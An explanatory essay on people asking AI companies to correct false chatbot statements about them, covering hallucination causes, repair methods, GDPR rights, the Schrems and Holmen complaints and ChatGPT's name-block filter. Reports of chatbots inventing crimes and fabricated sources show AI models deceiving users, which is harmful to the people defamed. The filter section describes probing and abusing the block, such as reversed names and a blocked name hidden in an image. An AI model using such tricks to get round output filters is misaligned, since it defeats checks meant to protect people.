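# Individual correction requests as a way to fix false beliefs in AI models

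## What a correction request asks a model's maker to change

A correction request is a demand by a person or firm (the requester) that an AI company stop its system from stating something false about them, or make it state the truth. For example, a bookkeeper in Ghent types her own name into a chatbot, and the answer includes a conviction for fraud in 2016. She has never been charged with anything, so she writes to the company that runs the chatbot and asks it to correct the error.

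The bookkeeper is imaginary, but real people have been sending such requests since at least the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some rely on data protection law, some go to court and some fill in a company's own form. The larger proposal is that many such requests might together correct many of the falsehoods in AI models, since each requester knows the truth about one small matter. Whether this would work depends on what the company would have to change, which is much less obvious with a language model than with a newspaper archive or a customer database.

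### How a model produces a statement about a person

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that computes its answers from billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This process does not index the text by people's names.

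To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers on different days. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) compares correcting a language model with correcting a database. An engineer can find every database query that returns a given person's data. But a language model accepts any text as input, and a small change in that text can produce a quite different answer, so nobody can check every question that might bring up the bookkeeper.

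Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, usually by web search, and gives them to the model along with the question. The sentence about fraud may then come from the weights, a fetched page, or both.

### A false document, a namesake or an invention

Perhaps someone published a false accusation against the bookkeeper, and the page ended up in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the causes of error as "garbage in, garbage out": large bodies of training text contain many mistakes, and models reproduce some of them. This is the easiest case for a requester, because a false document exists and has a publisher.

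Or perhaps another woman of the same name did commit fraud. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac faced a similar mix-up in late 2025, when a First Nation near Halifax cancelled his concert after reading a Google AI summary that said he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him* reports that he later learned the claims came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. He sued Google but has since ended the suit, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) cites credit agencies that made this kind of mistake before chatbots existed, marking people's files as criminal because their names resembled those of people under government sanctions.

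Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, deliberately produced such mix-ups. They took 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people or things on average, gave five language models the top five retrieved passages for each name, and asked for a biography. Four of the models tended to combine several people into one. A biography of "Dick Hanley" took its birth year, 1936, from a swimmer and its year of death, 1970, from a man in American football. Someone who checked each claim separately would have passed all of them. The models date from 2023, and the ChatGPT version of the time did clearly better, so the rates probably do not apply to current systems, but MacIsaac's case suggests that the error still occurs.

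A requester whom a model has confused with a namesake has no false page to point to, since each page is accurate about someone. She also has to send more than her name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested models on historical figures of the Mongol world, and every model scored zero on seven pairs of different people with identical names when given only the names. Telling them apart took dates, family ties and political setting. The bookkeeper's letter would similarly need to give her year of birth, town and employer.

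The last possibility is that no document connects anyone of her name with fraud. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. When they asked three well-known chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

Their explanation is statistical, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true, and they prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that yes-or-no judgement. For birthdays the judgement is hopeless unless the model has seen the date, because no pattern connects a name to a day. To estimate how much a model has not seen, they borrow an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations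 that turn up exactly once indicates how much is still missing. In a simplified setting of such patternless facts, this gives, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies, which is usually small at this stage. With a billion examples, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

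The bound applies to a model that has had only its main training. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too little because most standard tests give a point for a correct guess and nothing for admitting ignorance.

Binns and Edwards describe how a model could invent a criminal record for someone. Suppose the training data mention nobody called Mia Müller, but texts containing "Mia" and texts containing "Müller" both happen to discuss liars more often than usual. The model is then more likely to follow the full name with "has lied".

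If the model invented the claim about the bookkeeper, the company has no record to correct. Its engineers can search the training data for her name beside the word "fraud" and find nothing. The claim comes from the same weights that produce every other answer. Citations may not help either. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports on a suit against Google in which the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that its AI platforms backed false claims about him with fabricated sources. From outside the company, the bookkeeper usually cannot tell which of these causes is behind the claim about her.

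### What counts as a model belief

A model belief, here, is a statement that a model gives or acts on consistently across different ways of asking. The definition has to rest on behaviour because nobody can look up what a model holds about the bookkeeper, and it implies nothing about consciousness. Binns and Edwards offer "propensity to output certain sentences" to readers who dislike talk of models knowing facts. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) gives a more formal version, an association between a person, a property and a value (the bookkeeper, criminal record, fraud) that a user can recover by querying the model. The definition includes "acts on" to cover cases where nobody ever sees the false sentence, such as a model that sorts job applications and ranks the bookkeeper's last.

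DeepSeek gave three different birthdays, so by this test it had no belief about the date and was guessing each time. If the bookkeeper asks in ten different ways and the model mentions fraud nine times, the company has a specific belief to replace. If the model mentions it only once, the remedy is to make the model guess less about private people, which changes its answers about everyone.

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much of what models produce about private people is guesswork. In the study, 303 EU residents tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant entered a full name, chose three attributes out of fifty and supplied the true values. Software then asked the model about each attribute in up to five wordings. The model's top guess was right 45% of the time, but accuracy varied widely by attribute.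 It was right about sex for 94% of those who asked, date of birth for 2 people out of 44, and occupation for 2 out of 30.

Accuracy was 50% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% among the rest, which suggests that many answers were inferred from the name alone. Answers were correct about twice as often for attributes that participants had seen or posted online as for other attributes (61% against 32%). This suggests memorization of real web pages, though sex, the easiest attribute to guess, was also among the attributes most often online.

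### Four places to make the repair

The company can change the training data, the weights, the retrieved text or the output, and each change would have a different effect for the bookkeeper.

The company can remove or correct the offending text in its training data and train a new model from scratch. If a false article caused the trouble and the engineers find every copy, the new model never learns the accusation, but the old model keeps producing it until the company withdraws it. If the cause was a namesake, the engineers have nothing false to delete and can at best add text that makes clear there are two women. If the model invented the accusation, they have even less to work on, although a few accurate pages about the bookkeeper might give the new model facts to learn instead of guessing. Binns and Edwards rate retraining without the unwanted content as effective but fairly costly.

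Engineers can also alter the existing model's weights. Knowledge editing makes a small calculated change meant to replace one fact, unlearning tries to remove information without replacing it, and fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of texts. If the change works, the false claim of fraud disappears from answers that rely on the model alone, but retrieval can still bring it back from any web page that repeats it. The change may also not carry over to related questions. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) edited GPT-J, a small open model, to change the name of the US president. The model then gave the new name when asked the test question, but still gave the old one when asked a related question. If the model invented the claim, it is also unclear which fact to replace, because a model that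 no longer produces a claim of fraud might produce one of embezzlement.

The company can change the text that the model retrieves, either by keeping a false page out of its search results or by adding a correct statement to the documents the model receives. This can take effect at once, but it does not change the model's weights, so an answer given without a web search may still repeat the false claim. Binns and Edwards warn that even when a model is given good pages, it may summarise them wrongly or fall back on its training.

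An output filter is software outside the model that checks an answer and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. A filter on the bookkeeper's name would stop the accusation whenever the name appears in that form. It would probably also block harmless answers about her and about everyone who shares her name, and it might miss the accusation when a user asks about "the bookkeeper at" her firm. A filter that only blocks can at most stop the false claim, while a correction request may also ask for the true one to be stated. Binns and Edwards object that measures of this kind leave the information in the model unchanged and are easy to get around, by accident or on purpose. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) classifies them as "band-aid approaches", separate from methods that fix the model.

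### The legal rights behind a request

In Europe the bookkeeper can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed.

Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. According to *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (2025), the principle aims to protect people from being misrepresented through their data and from the consequences.

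Article 16 gives individuals the right of rectification, which requires the controller to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when the controller processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and information.

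Comparable rights exist elsewhere. Since 2023, California has let residents ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information it holds about them, and Binns and Edwards count more than 120 jurisdictions outside Europe with some kind of data protection law.

Whether these rights apply to a model's weights is disputed. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold that a language model contains no personal data, because training turns the text into abstract numbers. Nolte and colleagues reply that the format is irrelevant, because a compressed file is also unreadable but is still personal data if someone can recover the person's details from it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that each case needs its own assessment. If Hamburg is right, the bookkeeper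 has no right to have the weights changed. Regulators have already received complaints that OpenAI breached the duty of accuracy, over a wrong date of birth and an invented murder.

### Why ask individuals, and why doubt it

The argument for individual correction requests is that each report comes from the person best placed to make it, so the company needs no central list of errors. The bookkeeper knows for certain that she has no conviction, and she has a strong motive to report the error. Kalai and colleagues' result strengthens the argument. Models go wrong most on patternless facts that the training data mention once or never, and a company has no second source to check those facts against. Staufer and Morehouse could grade GPT-4o on 303 private people only because the participants supplied the correct answers.

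But few people look for such errors. In a survey of 155 EU residents that Staufer and Morehouse ran before the test, 60% were interested in a tool that shows what a model generates about them, and convictions were among the attributes that worried respondents most. Yet when the 303 participants in the test used the tool, only three chose to check convictions. MacIsaac learned of the error about him only when he lost a concert. Of the 303, 72% said they would want models to erase or correct personal data about them, but saying so in a survey takes little effort. Nearly 70% had questions about the request process, most often about how to submit a request. Surely far fewer than 72% would write one.

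Some people who request corrections will lie. A man who was convicted of fraud can send the same letter as the bookkeeper who wasn't. Her report is useful because the company doesn't already know the facts, but that also makes his lie hard to catch. An official certificate might settle a question about a criminal record, but no such document exists for a disputed quotation or a rumour of misconduct.

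The repair may also be superficial. Binns and Edwards found in 2024 that when AI companies offered any remedy, they preferred filters. A requester sees only the model's answers, and a blocked web page, a rule that rewrites one sentence and a corrected model can all remove the false claim from the answer the bookkeeper gets on the day she checks. To have a chance of telling which fix was made, she would have to rephrase the question, ask it in other languages and switch off web search.

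## Two complaints about ChatGPT: a wrong date of birth and an invented murder

Two Europeans have taken correction requests like the bookkeeper's to a regulator, and their cases show in unusual detail how OpenAI responds. The Vienna non-profit noyb, which brings data protection cases, filed both complaints, one about a wrong date of birth and the other about a murder that never happened.

### The date of birth

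noyb describes its first client only as a public figure, but Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date for his birthday instead of answering that it had no such information. On 4 December 2023 Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and to disclose what data it held about him and where they came from.

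OpenAI replied on 7 February 2024 that it could not correct the date. It could block data when a prompt contained Schrems's name, but it could not block the date of birth alone, so the filter would have removed everything else about him too. OpenAI added that such a broad block would harm the public's right to be informed, because Schrems is a public figure. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company as saying that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". noyb says OpenAI also disclosed nothing about the data it processed, their sources or their recipients.

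The argument about the public's right to be informed applies only to people the public has some reason to ask about. If the bookkeeper had sent the same letter, OpenAI could have blocked every answer about her, which would mainly have affected people who share her name and any clients who look her up. Under OpenAI's reasoning, then, a public figure gets no remedy, while a private person might get a much broader one than she asked for.

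I think OpenAI's other claim, that it couldn't block just the date, deserves more sympathy than noyb gives it.

If the model is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did about Adam Kalai's birthday, a filter that blocked one wrong day of the year would miss 363 others. The filter would have to block any sentence that gives a birthday for Schrems, in any language, and let everything else through. A second language model could probably do this today, so the reply of February 2024 may reflect the filters OpenAI had at the time more than a limit of the technology.

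noyb filed its complaint with the DSB, Austria's data protection authority, on 29 April 2024. Its answer to OpenAI is that technical impossibility does not suspend the law. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every chatbot, since all of them sometimes get people wrong. What noyb actually requested was more modest: an investigation into how OpenAI processes personal data and keeps them accurate, an order to answer the access request and bring the processing into line with the GDPR, and a fine.

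The access request could help Schrems get the date corrected, because if a web page gives the wrong birthday, he can write to its publisher. As long as OpenAI names no sources, he can't tell whether the error came from a page like that or from the model itself.

### The murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private individual from Trondheim, Norway, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. He asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint noyb (2025) filed with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, on 20 March 2025, ChatGPT answered that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in December 2020. It added that he had been convicted of murdering them and of attempting to murder his third son, and was serving 21 years, the maximum sentence in Norway.

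The crime was invented, but some of the details were right. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb calls the real age gap between them "eerily similar" to the one in the story. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear how the answer came about. Trondheim is a large city by Norwegian standards, so the model could have guessed it from a Norwegian name, but it would have been less likely to guess three sons. Perhaps the training data contained a little information about the family and the model made up a story around it, but only OpenAI could check this.

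The accurate details also make the story more harmful, because someone who knows Holmen would recognise his town and family and could not easily assume the story was about another man of the same name. Holmen told noyb he was most scared that somebody could read the answer and believe it.

He complained to OpenAI and got what noyb calls a template answer. noyb then asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also asked for a limit on the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. Nolte and colleagues put the maximum fine for this class of breach at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

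Schrems can give OpenAI his real birthday, but it is not obvious what the fine-tuning should teach the model about Holmen. The best answer to "who is he?" is probably that he is a private person about whom the model has no reliable information, and OpenAI could train the model to say so. It could instead train the model on his true biography, but that would put more of his personal data into the weights than he presumably wants there. noyb asks for "accurate results" and does not specify which approach OpenAI should take.

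The complaint also quotes only one answer to one question, so it is unclear whether the murder claim was a consistent belief of the model, which fine-tuning could target, or a single guess.

### What web search changed

By the time noyb filed the second complaint, OpenAI had released a new model that searches the web when users ask who someone is. The complaint says only that this might make the false story less likely, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), published the same day, says that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI says that the complaint relates to a version of ChatGPT that has since gained online search, and that this improves accuracy.

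So the false answer disappeared before any regulator had ruled, apparently for reasons unrelated to Holmen's request. OpenAI added search for its users in general, which probably helped many people who had never complained. That counts somewhat against the idea that models will be corrected through individual requests, though complaints like these may have given OpenAI a reason to work on the problem.

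noyb is not satisfied, because the false data may still be in the system. It argues that Holmen cannot be sure the output is gone for good unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. This fits poorly with the complaint itself, which asks only for fine-tuning. noyb also points out that ChatGPT by default uses people's conversations for training, so the false story could itself end up as training text, and that the original conversation still existed when it filed.

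A useful check would have been to ask the new model about Holmen many times with web search turned off, but noyb reports no such test. Search results for his name now presumably include news coverage of the complaint, which should help a model that reads them.

### How both cases reached Ireland

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI triggered this rule in February 2024 by establishing OpenAI Ireland Limited. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore leads cross-border cases involving OpenAI.

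noyb tried to avoid this. In the Holmen complaint it argued that the decisions about the model are made in San Francisco, and that the Irish company has a shared office and 22 employees visible on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer roles. It suspected that OpenAI had opened the office to enjoy "protection by inaction" from the DPC. It also cited Italy's authority, which had opened its own investigation into Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in March 2024 despite the Irish office.

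The argument failed in both cases. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the DSB attempted conciliation in May 2024 and said it would send Schrems's complaint to Ireland if that failed. In June OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request, but noyb considered the reply still incomplete. In September the DSB concluded that the case was not Austria's alone, and on 20 January 2025 the DPC moved it to a complaint-handling unit. The log has no later entries, and noyb still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

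Holmen's complaint took about three months to reach the same authority. noyb's log ends on 30 June 2025 with an update from the DPC as lead authority. In October 2026, Jansen wrote in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the DPC was handling the complaint. Neither case appears to have produced a decision by December 2026, three years after Schrems first wrote to OpenAI.

Other complaints about ChatGPT have not been much more successful. The Cross-Border Data Forum mentions at least five in France and one in Poland, which the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed over invented biographical details. It counts only one final GDPR decision in Europe about the period of ChatGPT's launch, a €15 million fine from the Italian authority over issues such as legal basis, transparency and age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 but did not publish its reasons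 at the time.

Regulators have achieved more with measures that affect everyone. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of having their data used for training. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. These interventions took weeks or months, but neither made a company correct a statement about a particular person.

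### What one persistent requester got

One individual complaint against OpenAI was resolved in Dublin. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns an unnamed person who wrote to OpenAI on 17 June 2023. They asked for a copy of all personal data about them that OpenAI had used to train any model, its legal grounds for using the data, and the names of the third parties it had obtained data from or shared data with.

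In this case, the person requested access to their data and later objected to its use for training. They did not ask for rectification, and no mention of a false statement by ChatGPT appears in the record. The case is still informative because a company has to find a person's data in its training data before it can correct it.

The requester was unhappy with OpenAI's first response and complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023, which passed the case to the DPC in April 2024. The DPC wrote to OpenAI in September 2024. Three weeks later, OpenAI sent the requester a copy of the personal data it held and information about how it trains on, shares and retains data. The requester replied the next day that their data were still not easily accessible. They also objected to the use of their data for training, including data that search engines can find.

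OpenAI replied on 4 November 2024 that its training data are unstructured and not linked to particular identities, and that it has no index, like a search engine's, for finding the data about one person. It said it could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find everything about the person. It had searched for the requester's email address and found no instances. It promised to filter the requester's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

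The DPC asked the requester to object by a deadline if they were dissatisfied. It heard nothing, so it treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. The process took almost 23 months from the first letter to the signed record.

A search of this kind would not help the bookkeeper much. An article that accuses her of fraud would contain her name but probably not her email address. A search for her name would find the article, but also every page about other people with the same name, and someone would have to work out which pages were about her. The lack of an index is also partly a choice. Search engines index enormous amounts of text by word, and de Graaf argues that AI companies could at least record where their training data came from.

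The promise about future training does not correct the models already in use. And if the filter removes accurate pages about a person, later models have fewer facts to learn about them and may guess more.

Nolte and colleagues suggest answering access requests by questioning the model itself. The company could use a standard set of prompts or let the person propose some, vary the conditions, and treat details that recur as probably stored. It would have to warn that the results are approximate and that the model may invent things. For someone like Holmen, this would be more useful than a search of the training data because it could reveal inventions that appear in no document. The DPC's record does not mention any such test.

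### Whether a model contains personal data

What a correction request can cover depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data, which is disputed. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) is the best-known statement of the view that it does not. Denmark's data protection authority agrees, and has compared models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregated results.

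According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, Hamburg's position is that storing a model does not count as processing personal data, but people can still ask a provider or operator for information, deletion or correction concerning a system's inputs and outputs. The bookkeeper could therefore demand that the chatbot stop calling her a fraudster.

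Nolte and colleagues reject the comparison with statistical reports, because nobody can type a name into a report and get back details about that person. They argue that data can be personal without being fully accurate, since even a blurred photograph can identify someone. They also cite their edit of GPT-J, which suggests that the US president's name was stored in the weights.

The experiment is good evidence about presidents but weaker evidence about bookkeepers, who appear in far less training text. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position that allows for this difference. It holds that a model contains only the few personal data it has memorised because they occurred often in training, and that the right prompt can retrieve them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt has to be decided for each application.

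Other regulators have moved away from Hamburg's position. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, takes a case-by-case approach. As Nolte and colleagues summarise it, a model falls outside the GDPR only if nobody can extract personal data from it by reasonable means and its outputs do not relate to the people whose data it was trained on. They call this a very high bar. The DPC, which requested the opinion, now has to decide what it means for Schrems and Holmen.

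An argument based on memorisation supports corrections most strongly for well-known people, whose details a model has seen many times, and most weakly for private people, about whom it mostly invents details. Yet private people are the least likely to be protected by other sources that contradict the error.

### Whether an invention counts as personal data

Holmen's case raises a further problem, since the murder was never in anybody's data. According to Jansen, whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual.

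Holmen has a strong case by this test. He asked a factual question, and the answer read like an encyclopaedia entry, with his full name, his town and a date. If a user had asked for a crime story with a villain called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the same sentences would have looked like fiction. Some cases in between will be harder, such as when a user asks the model to speculate about a neighbour's past.

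The text of the GDPR also favours Holmen. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that this covers subjective information as well as objective facts. Excluding false statements would make little sense, because the right of rectification applies only to inaccurate data. OpenAI could reply that existing cases concern records that someone wrote and kept, whereas ChatGPT composes a new sentence each time. But once the sentence is on a user's screen, or saved in a conversation, it is hard to see why its origin should matter to the person it describes.

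This would settle whether the answer is personal data, but not whether the weights are. Even if the murder story is personal data, it may not have existed until ChatGPT produced it. OpenAI could then argue that it only has to stop ChatGPT from giving that answer.

### Whether hiding a false statement is enough

noyb's view is that a company may not hide false information from users while it goes on processing that information internally, because the GDPR applies to internal data just as much as to shared data. If so, neither an output filter nor a web search that happens to produce a better answer would satisfy the accuracy principle. The argument assumes that the false information is in the model, so it depends on the dispute about weights. It is more convincing for a birthday that ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong than for a murder story it may have told once.

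If Hamburg is right that only inputs and outputs are covered, a filter that reliably stops the false statement should be enough. Nolte and colleagues disagree with Hamburg about the weights, but they write that some providers may not need to remove specific data from a trained model and could filter the results instead.

The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce, which coordinated the national investigations, gave preliminary views in May 2024. The law firm William Fry reports that the taskforce considered the purpose of the processing to be training the model, not providing accurate information. This could help OpenAI, because accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the processing. But the taskforce also warned that users may take invented output as fact, and it expected OpenAI to explain properly to them how ChatGPT generates its answers.

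OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. noyb replies that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer saying it may not be true. A general warning also does little for Holmen, because readers still can't tell which part of the answer is wrong.

The taskforce rejected OpenAI's main defence against Schrems. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes its conclusion that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The conclusion does not specify which repair the law requires. The accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step", and what is reasonable may change as the tools improve. A company that could only block a whole name in 2024 may now be able to stop a single false claim, which would make it harder to justify refusing a request like Schrems's.

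## Blocking a name in ChatGPT's output

In February 2024, OpenAI told Schrems that it could block his name but could not block just one fact about him. By then it had probably been blocking at least one other name, that of the Australian mayor Brian Hood, since the spring of 2023. ChatGPT users who asked about Hood got an error message. In late 2024, users discovered several more blocked names, and their tests showed a good deal about how OpenAI's output filter works.

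### The mayor who reported a bribery scandal

In 2005, while Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and criminal proceedings went on for nearly a decade. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told him ChatGPT had named him as one of the guilty. He told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that it claimed he had spent 30 months in jail. The claim appeared in an answer of five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct.

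This error differs in kind from the invented murder in Holmen's case. Hood's name does appear in reports about bribery and criminal charges, and the model apparently confused the man who reported the crime with the people who committed it.

Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice" as a first step towards a defamation suit. Hood says OpenAI ignored the letter and then, after several reminders, replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. Meanwhile, he took his story to the press. By his account, OpenAI then changed the newer version of ChatGPT so that it described his role correctly, and made the older version return an error when someone asked about his past. He dropped the case because these changes reduced the damages he could expect and a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

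Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) gives a neater account, in which OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements within the 28 days Hood had allowed. Hood, who was directly involved, mentions no such agreement. The filter clearly existed, though. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that about a month after Hood threatened to sue, a reader noticed ChatGPT breaking on his name.

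### Six names and what is known about each

In late November 2024, Reddit users began asking why ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". Users soon found that it also could not output the names of Hood, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the CNBC presenter David Faber and the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza.

OpenAI has explained only one of the six blocked names, Mayer's. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it lifted the block within days. A spokesperson told The New York Times (*Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*) that the company does not comment on individual cases, but that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. The reasons given for the other five blocks are inferences, some much better supported than others.

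Hood's case is the best supported, because he complained and then saw the error message appear. Turley complained too, but only in public. In April 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that does not exist. In 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, he said that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. If his complaint led to the block, OpenAI acted on press coverage and did not tell him.

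Scorza posted on X in 2023 about how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted. Techdirt infers that OpenAI blocked his name in response, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Zittrain has lectured on the right to be forgotten, but says he never asked OpenAI to exclude him. Nobody has found a reason why Faber's name was blocked.

Ars Technica concluded that all these names were probably on the list because of complaints about false answers. Techdirt called this speculation, and the Ars reporter, Benj Edwards, defended it in Techdirt's comments, arguing that the filter is known to date from the dispute with Hood. But in his article, Edwards also reported that ChatGPT could output the name of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. So a complaint did not always get a name blocked, and if Zittrain is right, a name could be blocked without one.

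### How the filter works

OpenAI has not published the filter's design, but users' tests make the main steps fairly clear. ChatGPT displays the answer as the model writes it, while a separate program compares the text with a list of names. If the program finds a match, it stops the answer, displays a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ends the chat.

The program seems to look for an exact sequence of letters. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer". According to ZME Science, it would also discuss the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild as "David de Rothschild", but crashed as soon as it typed "David Mayer". When users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, it crashed again. The request did not contain the blocked name but the answer would have, so the program must check what the model writes. It may also check what the user types.

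Ars Technica also found that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, or in the Playground, a website where developers test the models. If OpenAI had removed the names by changing the model's weights, the errors should have appeared wherever the same model ran. The block was therefore in the ChatGPT app, and it did not change what the model had learned or tended to invent about Hood.

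Blocking the bookkeeper's name in ChatGPT would not help her with recruitment software that ranks her application last, because that software would probably use the model through the API. If she checked ChatGPT, she would see only an error and might think the problem was solved.

The filter was also easy to abuse. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, added "David Mayer" in faint lettering to a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped working when it processed the picture. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

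### What a name block costs other people

Long before ChatGPT existed, the Manchester theatre historian David Mayer had trouble because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. His family told The New York Times that this disrupted his travel, froze his payments and blocked his academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether its block on the name was related to him. Its filter had the same flaw as the watch list, because it matched a name that many people share.

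A simple calculation shows how quickly the cost grows. Suppose that $N$ people share a name and users ask about each of them equally often. Suppose too that the model makes the false claim in a share $f$ of its answers about the requester, and never about the others. A name block stops the answers about all $N$ people, but the share of stopped answers that contained the false claim is only

$$\frac{f}{N}$$

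If $f$ is 90% and the requester's name is unique, nine out of ten blocked answers were false, so the block works fairly well. If five people share the name, 82% of the blocked answers were harmless, and if a hundred people share it, more than 99% were.

The calculation slightly understates the block's benefits, because the block also protects people who share the name. Users often type only a name, so a false claim about one person may come up when they mean another. But the block also prevents uses of ChatGPT that have nothing to do with biography. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. ChatGPT would refuse, and the teacher might never work out why.

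When only six names are blocked, few people notice. Ars Technica guesses that hundreds or thousands of people are called David Mayer. If 10,000 people with different names each requested a block, and 100 people shared each name, the blocks would affect a million people, 99% of whom had not requested one. Name blocking is therefore a poor way to make corrections at scale, however easy each block is to add.

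Blocking a name also harms the person who requested the correction. Hood wanted people to know that he had exposed the bribery, and a block on his name hides that along with the false claim that he was convicted. If OpenAI had indeed taught the newer model the true story, ChatGPT users in late 2024 could no longer read it. Turley complained to The New York Times of being "falsely named in such accounts and then effectively erased". People who look up a professor and get an error message may also suspect that he has something to hide.

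### Blocking a claim instead of a name

A filter that blocked only the false claim would be more precise but much harder to build. In Hood's case, the true sentence "Hood exposed the bribery, and others faced criminal charges" uses almost the same words as the false sentence "Hood faced criminal charges over the bribery." A filter that looked for "Hood" near "bribery" and "charges" would block both.

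To be more precise, the filter has to identify who a sentence is about, what it claims about that person, and whether it asserts the claim or only mentions it. If it matches particular phrases, it will miss translations and rewordings such as "he did time for corruption". It may also block corrections that mention the false claim, such as "Hood never went to prison, although ChatGPT once said so".

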